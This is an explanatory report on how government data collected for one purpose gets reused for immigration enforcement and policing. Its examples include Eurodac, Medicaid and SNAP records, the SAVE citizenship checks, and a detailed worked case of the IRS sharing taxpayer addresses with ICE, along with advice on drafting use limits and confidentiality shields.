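In 2013 a new regulation let national police forces and Europol compare fingerprints with those in Eurodac when investigating terrorism and other serious crime. They had to check other databases first and have reasonable grounds for the search. The regulation's recitals state that police access changed Eurodac's original purpose.

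A third regulation, adopted in 2024, extended Eurodac's purposes to controlling irregular migration and supporting returns. It added facial images to the database and lowered the minimum age for taking biometric data from 14 to six. Most of the regulation began to apply in June 2026.

The EU made each of these changes openly, so they hardly count as function creep in Koops's sense. But a person who gave fingerprints to claim asylum could not refuse the later uses without giving up the claim. The conditions on police searches offer some protection, and a drafter who has to allow police access could borrow them. However, fingerprints from asylum applicants can stay in the database for ten years, and the law can change in that time.

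### Signs to look for in a new bill

A bill that widens a use limit may never mention purpose limitation. Section 508 appeared under a title called "Removing Obstacles to Investigating Terrorism". These are some things to search for:

- "Is to be treated as", "shall be considered" and "shall not be construed to". Look for them in the definitions and schedules as well as the main clauses, and work out what answer the facts would have given without them.
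- "Notwithstanding any other provision of law". Australia used an override of this kind to protect contact-tracing data, and the United States used one to open the census, so the reader has to check which laws it displaces.
- "Now or hereafter in the possession of", or any power over records an agency already holds. A fairer bill would apply only to data collected after respondents have been told about the new use.
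- "In connection with" a war, a crime or an emergency. "Necessary for" is narrower, especially if someone outside the requesting agency decides what is necessary.
- "Shall issue", where a court appears to have a say. A judge who must grant every properly completed application protects nobody from a weak one.
- Powers to amend a list by regulations. Check whether ministers can remove uses as easily as they can add them, and whether the test is what is necessary or what the minister considers necessary.
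- Missing duties. If the bill does not require the agency to correct its forms, record every request and publish the number, people may go on reporting under a promise that the law no longer supports.

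## Expansion by agencies without new legislation

A US agency can often widen the use of its data without a new statute. The Privacy Act normally forbids an agency from disclosing a person's record without written consent, but the Justice Department counts twelve exceptions. The most flexible is the exception for routine uses, because each agency writes its own list of those uses.

The term "routine use" is misleading. APDU (2026), an association of people who use public data, explains that it means a disclosure outside the agency, not an everyday task inside it. "Agency" here means a whole department, so one part of DHS does not need a routine use to pass a file to another, as long as the staff who receive the file need it for their work.

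The Act is also limited to US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it gives no rights to most of the immigrants ICE is looking for. It does not cover companies.

### From a notice to a combined file

Suppose a federal safety agency holds injury reports that name workers, and ICE wants the workers' addresses. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, adding immigration enforcement to the reports' routine uses. The public has 30 days to comment. This check is weak because the agency can proceed despite objections, and few injured workers read the Federal Register.

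The agency must then claim that the new use is compatible with the old one. Congress did not define "compatible", so the agency makes the first judgement. In the leading case, *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), Navy investigators had told the immigration service about a criminal inquiry into one of its special agents, Stephen Britt, who was also a Marine reservist. The Third Circuit held that this disclosure was not compatible and so fell outside the routine use exception. The court required a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the purpose of collecting a record and the purpose of disclosing it. The Navy had been investigating a possible crime, while the immigration service wanted to know whether it could trust Britt.

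The safety agency would probably fail this test, since preventing injuries has little in common with finding people to deport. But courts outside the Third Circuit do not have to follow *Britt*. The D.C. Circuit (2017), which hears many cases against federal agencies, noted that it had never settled what "compatible" means. A judge could read the word loosely enough to allow any disclosure that does not frustrate the original purpose. Even under that reading, the agency should consider whether the disclosure would lead workers to stop reporting injuries.

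Next, the two agencies sign an agreement on what data ICE will receive and how ICE may use it. Some of these agreements need a review board's approval under a 1988 law on computer matching, but many fall outside that law and may need no approval beyond that of the two agencies.

The transfer is easiest to challenge when the agency sends every record. The D.C. Circuit considered a DHS routine use that allowed disclosure to law enforcement only where the record "indicates a violation or potential violation of law". An injury report rarely indicates that the injured worker has broken any law. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Parolees' Names to Local Police* (1982) similarly advised the Parole Commission that it could justify giving parolees' names to local police as a routine use, but that if it had no reason to suspect a particular person, someone could challenge blanket disclosure as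 an unwarranted expansion of the exception. But people usually learn of a transfer after it has happened, when ICE already has the addresses. The Act lets them sue for damages in some cases.

Finally, ICE combines the addresses with other files. It must publish a notice of any new system of records, but it can describe the system broadly. Other parts of DHS can then use the data without a further routine use. Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* describes a "data lake" at USCIS that combines Social Security numbers, biometric data, and tax, employment and medical records, among others. An officer who finds an address in a system like that may have no way to know it came from an injury report.

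### The Computer Matching Act

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 amended the Privacy Act to regulate how agencies compare whole databases, for example by checking welfare rolls against federal payrolls. The agencies must first sign a written agreement that states the purpose, the legal authority, the records involved and the expected savings. The agreement must also say when they will destroy the records, and restrict copying the records or passing them on. Each agency's Data Integrity Board, made up of senior officials, must approve the agreement, and the public must receive notice. An agreement can last up to 18 months and can be extended by up to a year.

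The most useful safeguard applies after the match. An agency normally can't cut off someone's benefit just because a computer found their name on two lists. It must first verify the information independently, tell the person and give them time to contest it. Someone mistaken for a person with the same name and date of birth can then explain the error.

However, the Act leaves out a great deal:

- It covers matches about federal benefits, debts from those benefits, and federal staff and payrolls. A match that ICE runs purely to find people to deport is outside it.
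- It exempts statistical and research matches that cannot affect decisions about particular people.
- It exempts a law enforcement agency that is gathering evidence against named people in an investigation it has already opened.
- It exempts certain tax matches and security checks, and since 2016 Congress has also exempted matches by inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs.
- It exempts most matches in which an agency uses only its own records.

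The last exemption gives an agency a reason to copy data into its own system before matching it. If the agency obtains a benefits file as a routine use and loads it into that system, it can argue that any later comparison uses only its own records. A drafter could close this gap by defining a match according to where the data originally came from.

### Executive Order 14243

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243. The White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025) argues that barriers between agencies cause duplication and inefficiency, and that removing them would make overpayments and fraud easier to detect. This argument is reasonable as far as it goes, since if someone claims the same benefit in two states, neither state can tell from its own list.

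The order goes much further than comparing lists of claimants. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), agency heads must give federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and authorise agencies to share and consolidate them. They must also secure "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, even when a third party holds the database. POGO, a watchdog group, objected that the order goes against good data security practice and serves deportation at the expense of privacy.

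An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so agencies still needed authority in existing law for each transfer. *H.R. 6749* (2025), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives that December, would codify the order. Meanwhile, the courts have had to decide programme by programme what existing statutes allow.

### Medicaid and immigration enforcement

Medicaid uses federal and state money to pay for health care for people on low incomes. Immigrants who are in the country illegally cannot enrol in the full programme, but every state must offer emergency cover to those who otherwise qualify. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) therefore holds the addresses of many people ICE wants to find.

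In June 2025 HHS gave immigration officials personal data on millions of Medicaid enrollees in a few states. In July a new agreement gave DHS daily access to the records of all 77 million enrollees, including home addresses and Social Security numbers. The government announced neither arrangement, according to The Independent's *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data*. The states learned about the sharing from the press, so they could not object beforehand.

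Twenty-two states sued, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked the sharing. The government relied on immigration statutes that give DHS access to information about immigrants in other agencies' files, and at the end of December the judge accepted this argument in part. From 5 January 2026 HHS could again give ICE basic biographical, location and contact details of immigrants living in the country illegally, which he found "clearly authorized by law". He still barred HHS from sharing detailed medical information, or any Medicaid data about citizens and lawful immigrants in the states that had sued. He wrote that the agencies' policies were "totally unclear" about what else they would share and why ICE needed it. Vollers reported in *ICE is using Medicaid data to find out where immigrants live* that the court set no limits in the 28 states that did not sue.

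HHS would have struggled to meet *Britt*'s test, because paying for someone's treatment has little in common with deporting them. But it didn't need a close link between the purposes once the judge found that a statute authorised the disclosure. The remaining ban rests largely on the agencies' failure to explain themselves, which they could try to correct, as DHS could have done after it lost the DACA case.

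The order has also been difficult to apply, because HHS has to sort enrollees by immigration status before it sends anything. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reported that, according to court filings, Medicaid officials had improperly given ICE data on millions of people, which ICE then passed to Palantir. *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* (Lotshaw, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the judge told both sides to agree on the proper scope of his injunction, because he was unsure how it applied to people with DACA. They have a reprieve from deportation but no legal status, so they do not fall clearly on either side of a line between legal and illegal immigrants.

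A Chicago clinic told the court about a patient who put off her first prenatal visit until her third trimester because she feared that enrolling in Medicaid could get her husband deported. By then she had complications that earlier visits could have addressed. Another patient refused to apply for Medicaid for her child, a US citizen. These cases show how data sharing can harm patients, but they don't establish how many patients it has harmed.

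### Food-assistance records

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 39 million people buy groceries, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration effort to add new restrictions, conditions to SNAP*. The states decide who qualifies and keep the applications, while the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) supervises them. USDA therefore had to ask the states for the files, which gave the states an advantage they did not have with Medicaid.

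In May 2025, USDA requested the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone who had applied for or received SNAP since January 2020, along with enough detail to calculate their benefits. In June it published a notice for a new system of records, which it would use to check eligibility and "strengthen SNAP and government program integrity". A later demand added immigration status, income and assets. USDA threatened California with the loss of up to $338 million for each quarter in which the state refused. These details come from *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

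Checking eligibility is close to SNAP's original purpose, so the demand was easier to defend than the Medicaid transfers. But USDA had also said it would share the data with bodies that do not run assistance programmes. It claimed authority under provisions of the SNAP Act on access to state records and applicants' information. The states argued that the real aim was a mass database for other purposes, such as immigration enforcement, and pointed out that USDA had removed from its website an assurance against that use.

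Judge Maxine Chesney has ruled for the states that refused three times, on different grounds each time. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture* summarises her reasons:

| Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|
| September 2025, temporary order | The SNAP Act lets states disclose household data only to people directly connected with running SNAP or other assistance programmes, and USDA planned to share it more widely |
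| October 2025, preliminary injunction | The Act allows states to disclose the data but does not require them to |
| February 2026, wider injunction | The Act requires USDA and the states to agree on a data and security protocol first, and they had not |

The states won all three rulings on the SNAP Act itself. A programme statute that names the permitted recipients and requires an agreed protocol gives a judge a more definite test than the word "compatible".

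The judge also found that USDA had not shown the data would help eliminate fraud. According to La Nación's *Cupones de alimentos en EE.UU*, GAO reported in 2023 that 11% of SNAP payments were improper, but USDA attributed only 1% to state errors about whether applicants' citizenship status made them eligible. Better data on immigration status would therefore probably save little, though other data fields might catch duplicate claims.

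The injunction stops USDA from withholding money from the states it protects, but USDA has already collected records from other states, including Nevada. Newsday reported that a federal judge in Washington declined to stop the collection in a separate case brought by privacy groups and SNAP recipients. On 13 October 2026, a Michigan judge paused the government's suit for that state's records until the California court rules on the same question (Varona, 2026, *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*).

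SNAP lost nearly 4.3 million beneficiaries between January 2025 and January 2026. Experts mainly attribute the drop to new eligibility requirements that Congress passed in 2025, so the figure shouldn't be used as a count of people frightened away by the data demands.

### SAVE

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) began in 1986 as a way to check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for public benefits. In March 2025, Executive Order 14248 directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to help states check the citizenship of voters. Two months later, DHS connected SAVE to Social Security records and allowed states to search for many people at once.

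The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes how the new version of SAVE works. A state uploads a voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. DHS passes these to the Social Security Administration, which looks for a match and sends back the person's full number and citizenship status. SAVE then either confirms that the voter is a citizen or prompts the state for more information. If it still cannot confirm citizenship, the state must contact the voter and ask for proof.

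States ran tens of millions of voter records through the system, and it wrongly flagged some eligible voters, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Some errors were probably predictable. One Louisiana voter had become a citizen, but her Social Security record did not show it, so the Supreme Court accepted that the new version would probably have required her to supply extra proof of citizenship. Social Security staff collected that information to run a pension scheme and may have had little reason to update it when someone naturalised, so data that is good enough for pensions can be much less accurate for checking citizenship.

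In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set aside the new version, holding that it violated the Privacy Act and the confidentiality provision of the Social Security Act. On 25 September the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend her ruling while the case continues, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*.

The majority relied on section 1373 of the immigration code, which Congress passed in 1996. It forbids anyone to restrict government bodies from sending DHS information about a person's citizenship or immigration status, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority concluded that this probably overrides confidentiality rules in other laws, since officials would otherwise have to break one law or the other. Justice Jackson, dissenting, argued that section 1373 only stops people and agencies from imposing restrictions, and that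 no official is restricting anything if Congress has made the record confidential. The majority called that distinction illusory, because an official who refuses to share a record is using the law to restrict access.

Jackson's reading fits the wording at least as well, and the Court decided the question without full briefing or oral argument. But a drafter now has to assume that an ordinary secrecy clause will not keep citizenship information from DHS. A new statute could expressly override section 1373, but collecting immigration status only if the reporting regime needs it is safer.

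The Supreme Court's order did not cover all of the government's uses of voter data. At least 16 states had voluntarily given their voter rolls to the Justice Department, which passed records on to Homeland Security Investigations, a part of ICE. That office received nearly 51 million Justice Department records for its election investigations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026), though the station did not report what kind of records they were. In October 2026 Judge Sooknanan ruled that the transfers violated the Privacy Act. She found that the Justice Department was in effect investigating every registered voter without a specific reason to suspect them. The department's own lawyers had warned against blanket disclosure for much the same reason in 1982.

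Later that month a California judge stopped ICE agents from visiting certain homes in nine states to question people about their voter status. The judge found that the government had relied on flawed data that targeted US citizens (Briseño 2026, *Judge Halts DHS Voter Probes Over Flawed Citizenship Data*).

### Signs of expansion in the paperwork

An agency usually leaves a record when it expands its use of reported data, even if it doesn't announce the change, so anyone monitoring a reporting regime should compare each new notice, agreement and data request with the previous version.

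| Change | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An amended notice | Whether the stated purpose has become broader than the programme | USDA's notice covered "government program integrity" as well as SNAP |
| A new recipient | Whether it does the same kind of work as the body that collected the data, and who else can get the data from it | HHS gave Medicaid records to ICE, which passed some to Palantir |
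| A changed matching key | Who becomes searchable who was not before | An immigration number finds only people who have dealt with the immigration system, but SAVE's use of Social Security numbers made most Americans searchable |
| A request for whole files | Whether the recipient has a reason to want each person's record | USDA asked for every SNAP applicant since January 2020, including people who no longer receive benefits |

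## Worked case: tax addresses and immigration enforcement, 2025–2026

In 2025, without any new legislation, the IRS gave taxpayers' home addresses to ICE under a paragraph of the tax code that it had previously read as forbidding this. Three groups of plaintiffs sued, and judges have examined almost every condition in that paragraph. The case is therefore unusually good evidence about which parts of a detailed use limit hold up.

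### Three definitions

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code took its current form in 1976. Judge Edwards (2026) recounted in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* that Congress was responding to Watergate and to White House efforts to harass people on an "enemies list". The section makes tax returns and return information confidential and bars any federal employee who obtains them, at the IRS or elsewhere, from disclosing them unless a listed exception applies.

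An investigator's access to an address depends on three overlapping definitions:

- "Return information" is almost anything the IRS holds about a person's taxes, including identity, income and debts, whoever supplied it.
- "Taxpayer return information" is the part that the taxpayer, or someone acting for the taxpayer, gave to the IRS.
- "Taxpayer identity" is the person's name, mailing address and taxpayer number, or any combination of them.

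The address on a tax return fits all three. This matters because investigators of non-tax crimes normally need a court order to see taxpayer return information. The judge must find reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime and that the information may be relevant, and the investigators must have no other reasonable way to get it. For other return information, such as financial papers police seized in a raid and sent to the IRS, paragraph (i)(2) requires only a written request.

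Judge Talwani (2026), in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, quoted the IRS manual's explanation that Congress created this scheme because it did not want investigators to get information from the IRS more easily than they could compel the taxpayer to hand it over.

Paragraph (i)(2) also provides that, for its purposes, a taxpayer's identity, which includes the address, "shall not be treated as taxpayer return information". An agency can therefore obtain the address by written request, without a judge's order.

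### What the letter must contain

Suppose ICE is investigating a man who has stayed in the country despite a final deportation order. Wilfully staying more than 90 days after such an order is a crime, so ICE can ask for his address under paragraph (i)(2). The head of the agency, its inspector general or one of certain Justice Department officials must make the request. It must give:

- his name and address
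- the tax years or other periods that the information relates to
- the criminal law that ICE is enforcing
- the specific reason why the information is or may be relevant.

The IRS may disclose the address only to employees who are "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal matter, and they may use it only for that matter. ICE must keep records of any further disclosure, store the information securely, limit access to it, and return it or make it undisclosable afterwards. If a request meets all the conditions, the IRS must comply.

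Deportation is usually a civil process, so ICE cannot use this paragraph to find the man solely to deport him. But the same address is useful for both prosecuting and deporting him. An ICE official told Judge Talwani's court that when officers lack the evidence for a prosecution, they take civil action instead, such as detention and removal. The restriction on use therefore has to separate criminal work from civil work that the same officers may do on the same day.

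### From 7.6 million names to 47,289 addresses

The IRS had long refused requests for addresses alone. Under its manual, such requests were invalid because the requester had to supply an address first. In February 2025 ICE asked for help locating about 700,000 people under final deportation orders. The two agencies signed an agreement on 7 April, and ten days later the IRS deleted the policy from its manual.

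The agreement repeated the conditions of paragraph (i)(2) almost word for word. ICE promised to supply each person's name and address, the tax period, the criminal law at issue, the reason for the request and the identity of the investigators. The IRS promised to return any request that did not meet these conditions. Talwani's account of the requests that followed shows that the IRS did so at first.

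| Date in 2025 | People in ICE's request | What the IRS did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 7,615,279 | Rejected it two days later |
| 24 June | About 7.3 million | Found it deficient, because it lacked a request from the agency head, specific reasons, the investigators' identities and a promise about use |
| 27 June | About 1.28 million | Accepted it, and disclosed 47,289 addresses on 7 August |

ICE called the people in its first request "the full alien population" and said it wanted to "enrich the data" with their latest addresses. It cited one crime, improper entry, for all of them. ICE is very unlikely to have had 7.6 million criminal investigations under way, and its explanation reads much more like a plan to update a database.

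For the third request, the IRS excluded people whose deportation orders were not more than 90 days overdue. It then searched for the rest by two methods, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). For 42,695 of the 47,289 people it found (about 90%), the IRS matched the name and taxpayer number from ICE against its own records without comparing addresses. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number to serve as a ZIP code. According to Thomson Reuters, the district court pointed out that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address.

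In February 2026 the IRS's chief risk and control officer, Dottie Romo, admitted that some of ICE's entries had read "Unknown Address" or had been missing a street name or number. She estimated that such entries accounted for less than 5% of the people whose addresses the IRS disclosed, which would be fewer than about 2,400 people.

That estimate is consistent with the figure of 42,695, which counts the cases in which the IRS skipped the address check. The estimate covers only how often ICE had supplied an address that looked incomplete. Neither number measures how many of the complete addresses were wrong.

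### February 2026: the agreement survives

Relying only on press reports, Centro de Trabajadores Unidos and three other groups filed the first lawsuit in March 2025, a month before the agencies signed the agreement. They later asked the courts to block the agreement, and the D.C. Circuit refused on 24 February 2026. Government counsel had conceded at the hearing that sharing on this scale was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026), but the court was deciding only whether the statute allowed it.

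The groups accepted that the IRS could send an address along with other information, but argued that it could not send one alone. The history of the deeming provision supports their argument. A 1978 Senate report explained that the IRS needed to attach a name and address so that the recipient would know whom the other information concerned. A 1982 conference report stated more explicitly that Congress's negotiators intended identity to count as taxpayer return information unless an agency also requested and received other information.

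The groups also pointed out that a separate paragraph of the section requires investigators to get a court order for tax information to find a fugitive. They thought it would make little sense to let ICE avoid that requirement by writing a letter, and they saw no reason for Congress to require an agency to supply an address in order to receive one.

Edwards, writing for the court, relied on the statute's wording. The deeming provision has no exception for requests that seek only an address. The paragraph requires the agency to provide "the name and address of the taxpayer" but does not specify the current address, so the agency can send an old one and ask for the latest. The paragraphs that require a court order also give access to the taxpayer's income and anything else the taxpayer filed.

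He declined to let legislative history override clear text, and he found the history mixed anyway. A Senate committee had written in 1981 that the paragraph already allowed the IRS to release current addresses to help find men who had broken the draft registration law. His reading follows the words of the statute closely, but the negotiators of 1982 probably did not intend it.

The deeming provision applies only within paragraph (i)(2), so under the paragraph on court proceedings an address still seems to count as taxpayer return information, which a prosecutor may not use at trial without a judge's permission. The groups also argued that Congress could not have intended this result. Edwards replied that an address could help investigators without ever being used in court. On his view, the statute is stricter about using an address as evidence than as a lead.

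The groups also argued that the IRS had reversed its policy without a proper explanation. This argument had succeeded for the DACA applicants but failed here. The agreement only described how the IRS would carry out duties it already had, so the court could not review it as a final decision. The court also reasoned that an explanation would make no difference, because the IRS had to follow the statute whatever its previous policy.

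The IRS therefore could not lawfully keep its old policy if ICE sent a valid request. Immigrants who had relied on that policy when they filed had less protection than the IRS had led them to believe.

### September 2026: the procedure fails

The second lawsuit, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), challenged what the IRS had actually done with ICE's file. The plaintiffs were a nonprofit that gives tax advice to people on low incomes, an association of small businesses and two labour unions. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the IRS to stop sharing data under paragraph (i)(2) unless it strictly complied with that paragraph's conditions.

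She found that the IRS had broken at least four conditions, according to Talwani's summary. It had not confirmed that ICE supplied an address for the taxpayer, had released the information to someone outside the permitted group, and had accepted a request that gave no individual reasons and no tax periods. She also held that the IRS had changed its policy without a reasoned explanation.

The government told the judge that a single ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. The plaintiffs argued that nobody could be personally and directly engaged in that many investigations, and that the law did not let the IRS give the data to a liaison or analyst to pass along. The government replied that an employee could be directly engaged in an investigation that began with "a high-level view of agency data".

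The plaintiffs had the stronger argument. An employee who spent a full working year of 2,000 hours on those 47,289 people would have about two and a half minutes for each.

On appeal, the IRS argued that the Center had not shown the agreement directly affected its core activities, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026). The government also relied on the February ruling. Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reported that Judge Patricia Millett, who had joined that ruling, asked the government's lawyer why the practice Romo described was not the agencies' real policy.

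On 8 September a unanimous panel upheld the order. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure broke the law in many ways, "most egregiously" by not requiring ICE to supply an actual address, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026). The procedure also failed to limit disclosure to people engaged in the criminal matter. Public Citizen, which represented the plaintiffs in the first lawsuit, interprets the ruling as also faulting the procedure for not requiring ICE to explain why the information was relevant.

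Congress required an address, and the IRS cannot replace that condition with one it prefers. When the government complained that the injunction hindered law enforcement, Pillard called this "a gripe with Congress, not the court". The government's practical objection to the address rule is still reasonable. A name and taxpayer number identify someone more reliably than a name and an old address, particularly when many people share a surname, so checking the address may do little to prevent mistakes.

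The injunction also requires the IRS to notify the court before it discloses anything. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, the appeals court thought this a fair balance because an unlawful disclosure would be difficult or impossible to undo and the IRS could file its notices under seal. The judges also warned that officials who wilfully and unlawfully disclose tax information face civil and criminal consequences.

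The two D.C. Circuit rulings are compatible because they addressed different issues. In its February ruling on the agreement, the court decided that the IRS may disclose an address alone in response to a valid request. In its September ruling on the procedure, it decided that ICE's requests were probably not valid because the IRS had stopped enforcing the agreement's requirements for an address and a properly involved recipient.

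This difference also explains why the court could review the procedure but not the agreement. The agreement restated the law, while the procedure departed from the agreement and determined what the IRS would release. Edwards knew about Romo's admission when he wrote the February opinion, but the groups in his case had challenged only the agreement's terms. He therefore left the question of compliance undecided, which allowed the later ruling to address it.

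### The addresses ICE already had

Neither ruling directly prevented ICE from using the 47,289 addresses. Kollar-Kotelly's order bound the IRS, and ICE was not a party to the case. She had told the Treasury Secretary to notify ICE that it must restrict access to the data and, after using it, return it or make it undisclosable, but that depended on ICE doing as the Treasury asked.

Four community organisations had sued ICE as well as the IRS in Massachusetts. One of them, in New Bedford, helps people file their taxes. It could not advise its members to break the law by not filing, but it no longer wanted to encourage them to file returns that might lead to their arrest.

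On 5 February 2026, Judge Talwani barred ICE and DHS from viewing, copying, using or acting on any of the data. She had earlier declined to issue a second injunction against the IRS because one was already in force.

ICE's own evidence had not helped its case. The agency had compared the IRS data with its list and found about 33,000 updated addresses, which it made available to an analysis team. ICE did not state in its declarations that this team carries out criminal investigations. The data was on the government computer of an unnamed "lead architect", whose job was to pass data between "the operators and other stakeholders". ICE did not say whether this person was an employee or a contractor. It promised to mark the data as restricted to criminal investigations once the data entered its databases.

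Talwani found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping data for criminal investigations separate from possible civil enforcement, according to Thomson Reuters. This goes further than a finding of misuse, because a court can act on it before the agency misuses an address. She also ordered ICE to give a copy of the ruling to the person whose computer held the data, according to FedScoop.

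The government appealed to the First Circuit. In its June brief, it argued that Talwani should not have granted the injunction and that the injunction was hindering criminal law enforcement (Sikes, 2026, *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE*). At the hearing on 7 October, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's use of the criminal exception could let it target nearly anyone's private returns (Manganis, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

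The First Circuit appears not to have ruled yet. If it lifts the injunction, ICE could open the file again, but section 6103 would still forbid ICE from using the addresses for civil deportation. The order barring the IRS from sending more addresses would also remain in effect.

### What each condition stopped

The table separates what the conditions achieved while the IRS was handling the requests from what they achieved once judges applied them.

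| Condition | While the IRS handled the requests | In court |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the head of the agency or another listed official | Helped to stop the request for 7.3 million people | Not a ground for the rulings |
| A criminal matter outside tax law | Removed people whose deportation orders were not more than 90 days overdue | Excluded civil deportation as a purpose |
| Name and address | Did not stop the third request | A ground for the September ruling |
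| Tax periods | Did not stop the third request | The district court found a violation |
| Specific reason | Helped to stop the request for 7.3 million | The district court found a violation |
| Recipient personally and directly engaged | Helped to stop the request for 7.3 million, but not the third | A ground for the September ruling |
| Use solely for the criminal matter | Helped to stop the request for 7.3 million, which lacked a promise about use | Behind the Massachusetts finding that ICE could not keep civil use apart |

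The conditions worked well while IRS staff checked them, blocking two requests that each covered more than seven million people. Once the IRS accepted a defective request, only a lawsuit could enforce the conditions, and by November ICE had held the addresses for more than three months. A drafter could reduce this risk by requiring someone outside both agencies to approve any request covering more than, say, 100 people.

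The condition on recipients probably does the most to prevent bulk transfers, although it sets no numerical limit. Each disclosure must go to an investigator who is working on that person's case. If ICE assigned 500 officers to its list of 1.28 million people, each officer would have about 2,560 investigations, and a court would be unlikely to believe that the officers were personally engaged in all of them.

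The address condition is weaker. After the February ruling, an agency can meet it with an old address, as long as it makes a good-faith effort to supply the last one in its files. A large agency can do that for most of the people it is looking for. If ICE also gave proper reasons and properly identified the tax periods and investigators, the IRS would have to send the addresses.

### Amending the paragraph

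The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could amend paragraph (i)(2) to settle the arguments in these cases. Congress could restore the IRS's old policy by applying the deeming provision only when an agency also asks for, and receives, other return information. This would turn the intention recorded in 1982 into law. An investigator who wanted only an address would then have to go to a judge, which would slow some legitimate cases, such as a search for a suspect in a large fraud.

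A narrower amendment would keep the written request but make bulk use harder. It would require a separate request for each person, naming the investigator responsible. The IRS would also have to check the supplied address against its own records before releasing anything.

It should also forbid ICE from using the address, or anything it finds through the address, in a civil deportation case. The word "solely" arguably does this already. But if officers go to the man's home in a criminal investigation, drop the charge and deport him, it would be hard to prove that they had misused the address. An express rule that covers leads and puts the burden of proof on ICE would work better.

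If Congress wanted to confirm the sharing, it would need to make three changes:

- Let agencies supply a taxpayer number instead of an address.
- Let a liaison officer or analyst receive the data for others.
- Add civil deportation to the permitted purposes.

The first change is defensible on its own, because a number is a better identifier. Together, the first two changes would remove the two obstacles the D.C. Circuit relied on in September. Any federal agency that enforces criminal law could then ask for taxpayers' addresses in bulk, because paragraph (i)(2) is not limited to immigrants or immigration crimes. The third change would apply only to people facing deportation, and it would require Congress to decide openly whether finding them is worth the risk that fewer immigrants will file tax returns.

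## Subpoenas, lawsuits and records requests

An agency may have to hand over reports it wants to keep to itself. Journalists can request them under freedom-of-information laws, injured people can seek them through lawsuits, and investigators can issue subpoenas, which are orders to produce documents or give evidence. Drafters may need a separate clause for each kind of demand, because courts read privileges narrowly and may refuse to extend one to a demand it does not mention.

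### Four kinds of shield

Suppose a US safety agency holds the factory's report about its hoist. The table shows what each kind of clause would block.

| Clause | Demand it blocks | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from freedom-of-information law | A journalist asks the agency for the report | An injured worker who sues may still get it |
| Immunity from discovery | The worker's lawyer demands the report before trial | The lawyer can question the safety manager about the fault |
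| Evidentiary bar | The lawyer offers the report in court | The lawyer can read it before trial and use it to find other evidence |
| Preservation of privilege | The lawyer argues that the firm gave up the secrecy of its legal advice by attaching it to the report | The lawyer can demand anything that was not already privileged |

A privilege is a right to keep something, such as a lawyer's advice, out of legal proceedings. People often lose it by showing the material to an outsider. If a reporting law has no clause preserving privilege, a cautious firm will leave anything its lawyers wrote out of its report, including their findings about the cause of an incident.

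An exemption from freedom-of-information law usually does not block discovery. Anyone can make a records request for any reason, but discovery depends on what a party needs for its case. Most courts have therefore concluded that an exemption does not automatically create a privilege, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982). One appeals court would weigh the litigant's need for the document against the government's need for confidentiality.

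### A shield that held

The statute in *Baldrige* blocked both discovery and requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The 1980 census showed that Denver and Essex County, New Jersey, had lost population. Both believed the Census Bureau had recorded occupied homes as vacant, and Denver argued the error would cost it federal money and seats in Congress and the state legislature. They wanted the Bureau's address lists to check the count. Essex County sued for them under the Act, and Denver sought them through discovery in a lawsuit about the count.

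The trial judges ordered the Bureau to release the lists under strict conditions. Denver's staff would have received them without names, sworn an oath of secrecy and used them only to correct the census. The Supreme Court unanimously refused both requests. The Census Act gave the Bureau no discretion to release what people had reported, so the lists fell within the exemption for information that another statute protects. The Act did not mention discovery, but the Court inferred a privilege from its strict ban on disclosure, and a litigant cannot overcome a privilege by showing a need for the document.

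The two governments lost even though they wanted the lists only for statistics. The Court thought that if city staff went door to door checking vacancies, residents might believe the Bureau had broken its promise even if it had not. But the ruling meant that local governments had to challenge the count without the best evidence of its errors.

A drafter should mention discovery expressly. In 1961 the Supreme Court refused to extend the Census Act's confidentiality protection to the copies of census reports that companies kept.

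### The same facts in another office

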